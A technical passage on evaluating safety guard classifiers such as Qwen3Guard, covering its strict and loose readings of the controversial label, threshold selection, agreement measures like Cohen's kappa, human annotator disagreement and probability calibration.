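Selecting the higher score also picks up some noise. On the replies in WildGuardTest, the strict reading scores 1.6 points higher in Qwen's evaluation, while in *RealGuard* the loose reading scores 0.4 points higher for the same 8-billion-parameter guard. Differences this small can reverse between two runs of the same test, and averaging the higher score from each test set always keeps the favourable result. The differences on Aegis and OpenAI Moderation are far too large to be noise, so selecting the higher score there mostly adapts the guard to each test set's policy.

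An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, leads to a similar conclusion. The Qwen team trained the 4-billion-parameter guard with and without the controversial label. These are the averages of its published scores:

| | Two labels | Three, strict | Three, loose | Three, better reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sets of prompts | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Seven sets of replies | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

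On prompts, adding the controversial label does not raise the score under either fixed reading, so the whole gain of 3.6 points comes from choosing between them. The third label gives the guard two possible boundaries, one on either side of the two-label guard's, and each suits some test sets better and others worse. On ToxicChat the two-label guard scores 71.1, between the strict 66.2 and the loose 80.9, and on Aegis it scores 86.1, between 75.3 and 90.9.

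On replies, the strict reading scores about one point higher than the two-label guard. Most of the gain comes from Think, a test set the Qwen team built from chatbots' reasoning, where F1 rises from 77.1 to 82.5. Without Think, the averages are 83.2 and 83.0, which is no real difference. The improvement on reasoning could matter to anyone training a chatbot that reasons before it answers, though it was measured on only one test set.

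Zhao and colleagues argue that the middle label makes the guard adaptable. An operator, unlike someone running a benchmark, knows which policy applies. On this view, scoring the guard under the wrong reading measures a mistake that no sensible operator would make. The argument is sound but limited. The score of 90.0 estimates how well the guard would do if each of seven operators picked the right reading, and 86.2 is the estimate if all seven had to share the strict one.

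The Qwen team used the test labels to choose whether to read controversial as safe or unsafe, but an operator has to choose before seeing the results. Knowing the policy may not be enough to choose correctly, because the guard's middle class came from unstable model verdicts, not written rules. The wrong choice lowers the score by 15.4 points on Aegis and 12.5 on OpenAI Moderation.

Later papers handle the two readings differently, which makes their comparisons hard to combine. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip that also presents two new guards, follows Qwen's method and calls it "best mode". Llama Guard 4, one of the guards in its comparison, has only two labels and so has one possible score per test set, while Qwen3Guard has two. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard's strict scores for replies throughout.

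*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states only that Qwen3Guard's output was mapped to binary labels, but its scores suggest the loose reading. It reports 75.0 for the 8-billion-parameter guard on Aegis, where Qwen reports 76.0 under the loose reading and 91.4 under the strict one. Its other scores for this guard are also about a point below Qwen's loose scores.

This affects the NExT-Guard paper's main claim. NExT-Guard, a method for checking a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, averages 90.8 on three sets of prompts, 6.4 points above the best streaming competitor in the paper's table. With the strict scores from Qwen's report, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream would average 90.7 on the same sets, reducing the lead to about 0.1 points. The complete-text guard would be ahead at 92.3. The exact margins are uncertain because the two evaluations are not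 identical, and several other guards also score about a point lower in NExT-Guard's table than in Qwen's. On replies, NExT-Guard would stay ahead under either reading.

### Choosing the reading for one service

An operator doesn't need a full benchmark to choose a reading, because the two readings differ only on controversial replies. It is enough to know how many of those the service's own policy forbids, and how bad each kind of error would be. If a missed unsafe reply costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $A$, the strict reading is cheaper when

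$$c > \frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If a miss is three times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 25%. The choice can then go as follows:

1. Collect replies from the chatbot and the kind of users that the guard will serve. Set part of them aside for the final test, keeping replies from the same conversation together.
2. Run the guard on the rest. Have people apply the service's written policy to a random sample of the controversial replies without seeing the guard's labels.
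3. Compare the share they mark unsafe with the cut-off, and choose the reading.
4. Fix the reading, along with the guard's version and its instructions.
5. Measure precision and recall on the replies set aside, including replies that the guard labelled Safe and Unsafe.

Suppose the drug-advice charity and the children's homework helper from the earlier example each label 200 controversial replies and use the 25% cut-off. The charity's policy forbids 12 of its replies (6%), so it should use the loose reading. The homework helper's policy forbids 150 (75%), so it should use the strict one. With 200 replies, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points, too small to change either decision. A service that found 27% would still be unsure, but the two readings work about equally well near the cut-off, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

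The last step needs fresh data because a choice made on one sample tends to look slightly better on that sample than on others. The effect is small with only two readings to compare, but it grows if the operator also compares several guards, sets of instructions and many thresholds on the same few hundred replies.

The sample has to come from the intended use, since $c$ depends on what people ask and how the chatbot answers. A public set full of attempts to trick the chatbot may give a very different $c$ from a set of ordinary homework questions. For rewards, the sample should contain the policy model's replies. These change during training, so the trainer should repeat the check on later replies.

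The operator may also want to read controversial as safe for some categories of harm and as unsafe for others. The charity, for example, may want to block borderline replies about self-harm but allow those about drugs. This is possible because the guard also outputs the category, but each category would need its own labelled sample, which is hard to collect for rare harms.

### A threshold in place of two readings

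With three labels, the operator can draw the line between safe and unsafe in only two places, on either side of controversial. If the guard instead gives each reply a continuous risk score, the operator can choose any threshold and flag every reply whose score reaches it.

The guards that Wang and colleagues trained on SafeAtlas-VL work this way. Such a guard assigns a probability to each of the five safety levels, computes the average level $\mu$ and converts it to a score from 0 to 100:

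$$s = 100 \times \frac{\mu - 1}{4}.$$

A reply that is equally likely to belong to level 2 or level 3 has an average level of 2.5 and a score of 37.5. A threshold of 20 would flag it, but one of 65 would not.

Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test set. They took the value with the highest F1 on the set's official validation data, or on SafeAtlas-VL's validation data if the set had none, and kept it fixed for the test. The thresholds range from 20 for several sets, including SafeRLHF, to 65 for OpenAI Moderation. Qwen3Guard's results fit this pattern, since it does better under the strict reading on SafeRLHF and under the loose reading on OpenAI Moderation. Two quite different guards needed adjusting in the same direction on these sets, which supports the view that the test sets follow different standards.

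Choosing the threshold on validation data avoids the main fault in Qwen's averages. The comparison is still uneven because Wang and colleagues' guard gets a threshold suited to each test set, while Qwen3Guard must use one reading for all of them. On four sets of text, their largest guard averages 83.7, against 82.5 for Qwen3Guard under the loose reading and 81.1 under the strict one. Taking the better reading on each set would raise Qwen3Guard to 84.2, slightly above their guard. For a fair comparison, Qwen3Guard's reading would have to be chosen on the same validation data as the threshold.

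The benefit of a finer scale is clearer when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes to name one of the five levels, which averaged between 77.9 and 78.7 across 11 tests. When they instead computed a continuous score from the same models' probabilities for the five labels, the averages rose to between 79.6 and 80.9. The training hadn't changed, so the gain of roughly two points probably comes from setting the threshold between safe and unsafe more precisely.

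Qwen3Guard may have similar room for improvement. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards by F1 and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a guard ranks unsafe text above safe text across all possible thresholds. Qwen3Guard has the highest average area under the curve, but its F1 on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation is lower than that of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model. Its ranking is therefore good, but its threshold is in the wrong place for those two sets. Moving the threshold requires the probabilities behind Qwen3Guard's labels, and how far an operator can trust those probabilities depends on their calibration.

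Having more settings to adjust also makes it easier to fit a test set by accident. *HaloGuard 2.0* avoids this by applying one rule per guard to all six of its sets of replies. Its base guard estimates the risk at each token and flags a reply if any estimate reaches 0.91 or if three in a row reach 0.86. The released guard's false alarms are concentrated on Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, and its misses on WildGuardTest, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. A higher threshold might help on Aegis 2.0 and a lower one on WildGuardTest. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF have many errors of both kinds, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind only by increasing the other.

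## Checking the labels against human judgement

To find out whether people would call a reply controversial when the guard does, someone has to compare the guard's labels with human labels that use the same three classes. The test sets in the previous section can't show this because they have only two labels.

### Human labels in Qwen's evaluation

The Qwen team used human labels at several points. Its automatic training labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against one hand-labelled set. For Think, the test set of chatbots' reasoning, the team gave BeaverTails prompts to reasoning models and had people label the reasoning and answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also includes confusion matrices, which show how often the guard gave each label to items with a given human label, but they cover only categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm. The guard did well on most categories and poorly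 on copyright, which was rare in the data.

Another set tests whether Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply at the right point. Annotators often disagree about the exact token at which a reply turns harmful, so the team split each reply into sentences, asked annotators to mark the first unsafe or controversial one, and discarded samples with inconsistent annotations. This left 813 samples with only a final answer and 569 that also included the chatbot's reasoning. In nearly 86% of the first group, the guard's first flag fell inside the sentence that annotators had marked.

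None of this tests the three severity labels against each other. F1 needs two classes, the category matrices start from content that is already unsafe, and the sentence marks don't distinguish unsafe from controversial. A three-by-three table of human labels against guard labels would show, for instance, how often the guard labels content Safe when people label it controversial, but the report has no such table. It also doesn't state how often the annotators agreed or how many samples the team discarded.

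The discarded samples matter because replies that people mark inconsistently are likely to be borderline. Zhang and colleagues also discarded samples when they tested ShieldLM. Three people labelled each test reply, with a consistency of about 78%, and the researchers then removed the controversial replies so that the comparison would be fair to tools with only two labels. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes the cases that a middle class is meant to capture.

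*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an idea of how much dropping texts that people disagree on can raise a model's score. The paper reanalyses labelling studies, not all of them about safety, and calls a text clear if two people agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the average agreement of 13 language models with a further human was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. If a quarter of the texts in a test set were ambiguous, overall agreement would be about 0.83, and dropping them would raise it to 0.89 without any change in the model.

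### A validation that keeps the disputed replies

Most replies from an ordinary chatbot are harmless, so a simple random sample would contain very few controversial ones. A better sample would include an equal number of replies from each of the guard's three labels, say 300. Recording how common each label is in the service's traffic makes it possible to weight the results to match that traffic.

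Several people should then use the annotation guide to label each reply independently, without seeing the guard's verdict. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate phones, follows such a procedure. Two experts judged each output without knowing which model had produced it, what the automatic scores were or what the other expert had decided. They could flag any label as ambiguous, and the researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the flagged cases.

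Labels pass more easily when people are shown a finished label and asked whether it is right. Reviewers who audited 4,500 items in SafeAtlas-VL, the dataset with five safety levels, found 94.3% of them correct. Wang and colleagues also had annotators compare pairs of items and choose the riskier one, or call a tie. When the two items came from adjacent levels, the annotators' choices matched the intended order in only 61.8% of cases and reversed it in about 16%. With two or more levels between the items, the match rose to 80.2%. The audit and the pairwise task are too different to compare directly, but the pairwise task gives a much better idea of how firm the boundaries between levels are.

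The form needs separate places for "this depends on context" and "I am unsure", as the annotation guide requires. Some scales merge the two. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) does this in its printed instructions for a language model that imitates human raters. The middle option covers replies that are "ambiguous, borderline, or lacking context", and a later line calls the same option "Unsure". A vote for that option doesn't show whether the reply needs a policy decision or a better-informed annotator.

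Individual votes have to be stored before annotators discuss them, because discussion can create agreement that wasn't there. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a guard for reasoning about images, three experts first labelled 50 samples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters, of 0.74 on samples where the three initial votes had all differed. Those votes contain no agreement, so the figure must describe a later round of labels. It shows that trained people can converge on a standard, but it doesn't measure how often they would disagree without help.

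The results should give agreement among people first, because readers need it to interpret the guard's score. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an automatic judge checked whether replies broke a rubric. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, so there was little room for the judge to do better. However, each annotator labelled only 30 replies, so the two-point gap could easily be chance.

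In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests with images and the answers to them, two annotators chose between allow, warn, review and refuse for 27,819 items. They agreed on 85.5%. Of their 4,032 disagreements, only 518 were between the two middle actions, warn and review. The other 87% involved allow or refuse, so the annotators had more trouble deciding whether an item called for a middle action than which one to choose. They agreed on 91.0% of the items where both chose a middle action, but this figure doesn't show that the middle is easier than the ends, because it excludes every item on which one annotator chose a middle action and the other chose allow or refuse.

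With five annotators for each of 900 replies, the validation would need 4,500 judgements. Raters in the DICES study, described below, took a median of two minutes per conversation to answer a long questionnaire. At that pace the validation would take 150 hours, which is little work compared with training a chatbot.

### Reading a three-by-three table

Suppose that people have labelled 300 replies, 100 in each class, and that a guard has labelled the same replies. The numbers are illustrative.

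| Human label | Guard: safe | Guard: controversial | Guard: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| Controversial | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The guard matches the human label on $95 + 50 + 80 = 225$ replies, so exact agreement is 75%. It correctly labels 95% of the safe replies and 80% of the unsafe ones, but only half of the controversial ones, which it mislabels as safe more often than as unsafe. An operator who uses the strict reading would therefore let through 30% of the replies that people consider controversial.

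Some agreement would occur even if the guard assigned its labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then, in the notation of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026),

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is the share of replies that people put in a class times the share that the guard puts there, summed over the three classes. People put a third of the replies in each class, and the guard's shares are 43.3%, 23.0% and 33.7%, so $p_e$ is one third. Kappa is then $(0.75 - 0.333)/(1 - 0.333) = 0.625$, which means that the guard's agreement with people is 62.5% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

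Kappa counts every error equally, though calling an unsafe reply safe is worse than calling it controversial. Quadratic-weighted kappa charges each error the square of its distance, which is 1 for a neighbouring class and 4 for a confusion of safe with unsafe. The table has 69 errors of the first kind and 6 of the second, for a total of $69 + 6 \times 4 = 93$. Random labels with the same class shares would cost 431 on average. The result is

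$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{93}{431} \approx 0.78.$$

Weighted kappa is higher than plain kappa because most of the guard's errors are between neighbouring classes. *SimInter* (2026), a paper on simulated users, treats weighted kappa as the proper main measure for ordered labels. The case for using it is weaker when one of the classes is controversial. The weights assume that controversial lies halfway between safe and unsafe, which fits mild harm better than a conflict between policies. For example, the homework helper's policy forbids the festival advice, so a verdict of Safe is completely wrong for that helper, but weighted kappa counts it as a small error.

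*BioDisclose* (2026) therefore reports results at the boundary that matters separately from results on the full scale. It grades how much dangerous biological detail a reply discloses on four levels. People applied the levels very consistently, with a kappa of 0.93. An automatic evaluator matched the final human labels 91.2% of the time, but its F1 averaged over the four levels was lower, at 81.7%, because it was less accurate on less common neighbouring levels. Its F1 at the boundary between tolerable and serious disclosure was 88.2%. A three-class guard has two such boundaries, one for each reading. In the illustrative table, the guard and people agree on 87% of replies under the strict reading and 86% under the loose one.

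Equal numbers of each class are convenient for the table but unlike real traffic. Suppose that people would call 90% of a service's replies safe, 7% controversial and 3% unsafe. If the guard makes errors at the same rates in each row, 10,000 replies would come out like this:

| Human label | Guard: safe | Guard: controversial | Guard: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (9,000) | 8,550 | 360 | 90 |
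| Controversial (700) | 210 | 350 | 140 |
| Unsafe (300) | 15 | 45 | 240 |

In the balanced sample, 80 of the 101 replies that the guard called unsafe really were, a precision of 79%. Here, precision is about 51% (240 of 470). It is lower because there are 30 safe replies for every unsafe one, so even a 1% error rate on safe replies produces 90 false alarms. The guard is no worse at recognising any class. The precision of the controversial label also falls, from 72% to 46%.

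The 51% estimate also rests on little evidence, because the 1% error rate comes from a single reply in the original sample. The estimate would be 43% with two such replies and 63% with none. Sampling from each guard label avoids this weakness. If annotators check 300 replies that the guard labelled unsafe, they measure the precision directly, to within about 6 percentage points.

Missed unsafe replies are harder to measure that way. Only 15 of the 8,775 replies that the guard calls safe are unsafe, so a random sample of 300 would contain no unsafe replies about 60% of the time. Finding none in 300 is still compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, the guard would miss 88 unsafe replies, which is nearly a quarter of all unsafe replies instead of 5%. The sample of replies labelled safe should therefore be larger than the other two samples and include extra replies to prompts that are likely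 to cause trouble.

Changing the mix of classes also changes the summary statistics. Exact agreement rises from 75% to 91%, but a guard that labelled everything safe would reach 90%. Kappa falls from 0.625 to 0.58. Two of the annotators in *SimInter* agreed on 93.3% of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.20, because nearly all the labels were positive and chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. For this reason, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports Gwet's AC1, whose correction for chance is less sensitive to a dominant class. For the 10,000 replies above, AC1 is about 0.90. A developer could truthfully describe the same guard with any of these numbers, so they should include the full table and the class shares with whichever one they put in the summary.

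### How people disagree about chatbot safety

The illustrative table assumes that each reply has one correct human label. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tests how well that assumption holds by collecting an unusually large number of votes on each conversation. In the first set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 votes on each conversation. The second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 votes each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

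Raters answered No, Yes or Unsure to 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A single Yes made the vote unsafe. A vote counted as unsure if it had no Yes and at least one Unsure. Under these rules, just over 60% of the votes were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The last figure doesn't measure how many replies depend on context, because the form had no option for that.

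In-house safety experts had labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They labelled about 105 conversations (30%) unsafe that the majority considered safe, and about 14 (4%) safe that the majority considered unsafe. A guard that copied the experts perfectly would therefore appear to raise about 105 false alarms when checked against the raters' majority.

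Differences between groups of raters depended on how Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard index of reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Some demographic traits mattered more than others, and the researchers could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and unclear questions.

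Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to make that separation. For each DICES rater, they had a program learn a short set of rules that predicts the rater's votes from features of the conversation, such as "the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared these rules with rules learned from the expert labels. Three patterns stood out:

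- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot answered safely. They had misread the task.
- Some considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't settle this.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the instructions didn't settle either.

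Clearer instructions would fix the first problem, but the other two need a policy decision. The method also revealed differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These explanations are plausible but incomplete. In tests on five language models acting as annotators, the same kind of rules predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels. Some of the group differences come from a single conversation each. The 43,050 votes that Oesterling and colleagues describe include those of the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, and carelessness may explain some of the apparent misreadings.

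Studies of other material suggest that group differences are real but often modest. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined how people label posts about American elections. The strongest association, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, was between political ideology and whether people called a post speculation. Most others were below 0.2. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher average harm scores than men did. Neither result carries over directly to chatbot replies, but both are reasons to record who the annotators were.

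Language models could replace so many human votes. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, had three models rate prompts derived from DICES and reported high reliability and little sensitivity to demographic differences. This is a drawback for validation because people in DICES did differ, and if the models agree with one another, their ratings can't be used to detect those differences.

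A single model's confidence isn't a dependable guide to human disagreement either. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared a commercial classifier with human votes on 142,658 online comments. The classifier's uncertainty had almost no correlation with how divided the raters were (−0.04), and it was often most confident about sarcastic comments that split them. Measuring its uncertainty on six narrower questions, about insults, threats and so on, raised the correlation to 0.60. The improvement didn't extend to specialised toxicity classifiers, whose ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement.

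Disagreement between models looks more useful, because *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models contradict one another much more on texts that also divide people. This gives some support to Qwen's method of finding controversial samples through conflicts between a strict and a loose model, although those two models differed only in their training data and may make the same mistakes. A developer could test the method directly by checking whether human votes are more divided on replies the guard labels Controversial than on other replies.

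### Majority labels or the full vote

Several votes are usually combined into one label by taking the majority. With few annotators, the result depends partly on chance. If 60% of all suitable annotators would call a reply safe and 40% unsafe, a panel of three will still label it unsafe 35% of the time. Using five annotators only lowers this to 32%. If 95% would agree on the label, a panel of three gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. Majority labels are therefore less reliable on the borderline replies that a middle class is supposed to catch.

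Majority labels can also hide consistent disagreement from a minority. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding those rules to the majority's. But their rules can only label a conversation unsafe, so each addition makes the combined policy stricter. A guard built that way would protect more groups from content they object to, but would also block more replies that most people want.

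Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves this information, but the totals alone don't show why annotators disagreed. If five annotators judge the festival advice under the charity's policy and five under the homework helper's, the vote will be five to five. Ten annotators who share one policy could also split five to five over the bus reply because the rule is unclear.

The remedy is to store the policy with each vote and take majorities only within a policy. An operator with one written policy gets a definite label for each reply and sends replies with close votes to a reviewer. A developer whose guard will serve many operators can label a reply controversial when the majorities under the permissive and restrictive policies conflict. Both should report the guard's results separately for unanimous and divided replies, because a guard that matches people on 95% of unanimous replies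 and 55% of divided ones needs different work from one that scores 85% on both.

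## Getting calibrated probabilities from the guard

A label doesn't show how close the decision was. A guard may label one reply Safe with a probability of 99% and another Safe with 45%, just ahead of 40% for Controversial. A reward based only on labels would be the same for both. Anyone who runs the guard on their own hardware can extract these probabilities with a few lines of code, but checking whether they are accurate takes more work.

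### Reading three probabilities from the guard's output

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Qwen3Guard's severity label comes before the category and the refusal flag, so the developer reads the logits at the position where that label begins, keeps the three that belong to the labels, and normalises them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{controversial}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

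Illustrative logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 give probabilities of 78.6% for safe, 17.5% for controversial and 3.9% for unsafe.

Normalising can hide a formatting failure. If the guard was about to write something other than a label, the three labels might hold only 2% of the total probability, and the formula would still scale them up to 100%. Recording their combined probability before normalising, and rejecting the result if it is low, helps catch this.

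A model's vocabulary often contains several versions of a word, such as "safe" and "Safe". In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of these versions for each label.

A tokenizer may split "Controversial" into several tokens, but the first token is enough to identify the label if the three labels all start with different tokens. In SafeAtlas-VL, the dataset with five safety levels, "safe core" and "safe leaning disputed" begin with the same word, so the first token can't distinguish them. The developer then has to feed each complete label to the guard and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

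Wang and colleagues instead average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that long labels don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. This can overcorrect. Suppose one label is a single token with a probability of 0.6, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 1 and 1. The guard is twice as likely to write the first label, but after averaging, the second scores higher, at 0.67 ($0.3^{1/3}$) compared with 0.6. Averaged scores may still rank replies well, but they are not the probabilities of the labels.

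Some guards write out their reasoning before the label, so the label probabilities depend on that reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that after a long passage of reasoning, these probabilities could be nearly equal across the labels or needlessly extreme.

Qwen3Guard-Stream doesn't require the developer to search for label tokens. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes its added classification head, a small layer that outputs a distribution over the classes at each token of the reply. The developer still has to decide which token's distribution to use for a reward, since an early one covers only part of the reply. Although the head outputs probabilities directly, they aren't necessarily calibrated.

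### Expected calibration error

A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the replies that it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% should have that label according to people. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ replies into $M$ bins by the probability of the chosen label, then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

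$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of replies in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them with the right label, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. An illustrative sample of 100 replies might look like this:

| Confidence | Replies | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
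|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 10 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 60% to 90% | 20 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| Above 90% | 70 | 96% | 80% | 16 points | 11.2 points |

The ECE is 13.7%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the guard is wrong about one reply in five despite an average confidence of 96%.

A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. If 90% of a service's replies are safe, a guard that gives every reply a 90% probability of being safe is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. Evaluating a guard therefore requires a measure of classification, such as F1, as well as a measure of calibration.

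With three classes, ECE also doesn't measure how the guard divides the remaining probability. Suppose one reply gets 70% safe, 28% controversial and 2% unsafe, and another gets 70% safe, 2% controversial and 28% unsafe. ECE uses only the 70%, although the second reply is far more likely to be unsafe. Repeating the calculation for each class fixes this. Each calculation groups all replies by the guard's probability for that class, then compares each group's average probability with the share of its replies that people put in that class.

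Even a per-class calibration error can make a rare class look better calibrated than it is. Suppose the guard gives 950 of 1,000 replies a 2% probability of being controversial, and people label 2% of them controversial. It gives the other 50 an average probability of 80%, but people label only 25 of them controversial. The error for the class is only $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$ points, although the probabilities for those 50 replies are 30 points too high on average. The gap in each bin, reported with the number of replies in it, is more informative than the total.

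### How well calibrated guards are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the first broad study of guard model calibration. It covers nine two-label guards, including three versions of Llama Guard, the two Aegis guards, WildGuard and MD-Judge, and tests them on 12 benchmarks. It measures calibration using 15 bins.

Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a classifier from HarmBench) on replies. An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. Most of the guards were overconfident, making most of their predictions with 90% confidence or higher. Even when WildGuard classified well, with an F1 of 92.8% on prompts written to trick a chatbot, its ECE was 34.9%.

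Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. These groups contain only 69 and 45 replies, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the other guards also varied widely. This is another reason to test a guard on the policy model's own replies before using it for rewards.

Some of the error came from the prompt. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a reply of a single space, which is harmless after any prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank reply an average 62.9% probability of being safe after the safe prompts, but only 16.4% after the unsafe ones. In GRPO, all the replies in a group answer the same prompt, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes part of this bias, but applying a fixed threshold does not.

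Jiang and colleagues provide newer measurements using smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average so that the result doesn't depend on where the bin boundaries fall. Smooth ECE is similar to binned ECE, but their values are not directly comparable. CoSApien, one of their test sets, has 200 prompts with unusual safety policies, such as those of a film production company.

| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix |
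|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| OSS-Safeguard 20B | 14.1% | 17.7% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues' reward model | 1.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |

The reward model in the last row was trained on data from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, so CoSApien is the fairer comparison, and the model does best there too. OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3-30B-Thinking reason before they answer, but they weren't better calibrated. All these measurements treat safety as a choice between two classes, so they don't test the controversial class. A developer who wants to use Qwen3Guard's three probabilities has to measure their calibration separately.

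### Recalibrating the probabilities

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every logit by a number $T$ before normalising. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. With $T = 2$, the illustrative probabilities above change from 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% to 59%, 28% and 13%. The order stays the same, so the label does too. The developer chooses the $T$ that maximises the overall probability of the correct labels in a validation set.

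Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on XSTest and applied it to the other test sets. On replies, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 points. For MD-Judge, which hadn't been overconfident, it rose by 3.1 points. A validation set closer to the target would probably help. But a single temperature can't correct a three-class guard that overstates controversial and understates unsafe, because it divides every class's logit by the same number. Correcting such a guard requires a separate adjustment to each class's logit, fitted on human-labelled replies.

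Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the guard's bias towards each class on an input with no content, such as a space, and divides that class's probability by the result. It lowered average ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards that can classify prompts. Liu and colleagues call the method "impressively effective" for prompts, which overstates changes of this size.

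The exception was WildGuard, whose average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method divides the safe probability by 0.995 and the unsafe probability by 0.005, which multiplies the odds of unsafe by about 200. A prompt that started at 1% unsafe becomes 67% unsafe. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two test sets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe. On replies, the five guards that gave a blank conversation at least an 89% probability of being safe also all got worse, by 6.6 to 21.9 points.

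Batch calibration makes a similar correction but divides by the average probabilities over a batch of real texts. This pulls the classes towards equal shares, which is a mistake if the true shares are unequal. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. It is a poor choice for rewards because a chatbot's replies become more uniformly safe during training, and the correction would then inflate the probability of the unsafe class.

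### Confidence and severity

A calibrated probability indicates how likely a label is to be right, as does agreement between several guards, but neither indicates how much harm a reply could do. A reward that falls as the probability of the "unsafe" label rises could therefore punish clear advice on dodging a bus fare more than a garbled recipe for explosives, if the guard gives the advice a higher probability of being unsafe.

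Yin and colleagues took the replies they had labelled with BingoGuard's severity levels and compared the average probability of the word "unsafe" at each level. They found only a weak relationship between probability and severity. Llama Guard 3's and MD-Judge's averages did not rise steadily with severity. BingoGuard's rose more steadily, but both BingoGuard and Llama Guard 3 averaged above 90% at every level, even the mildest.

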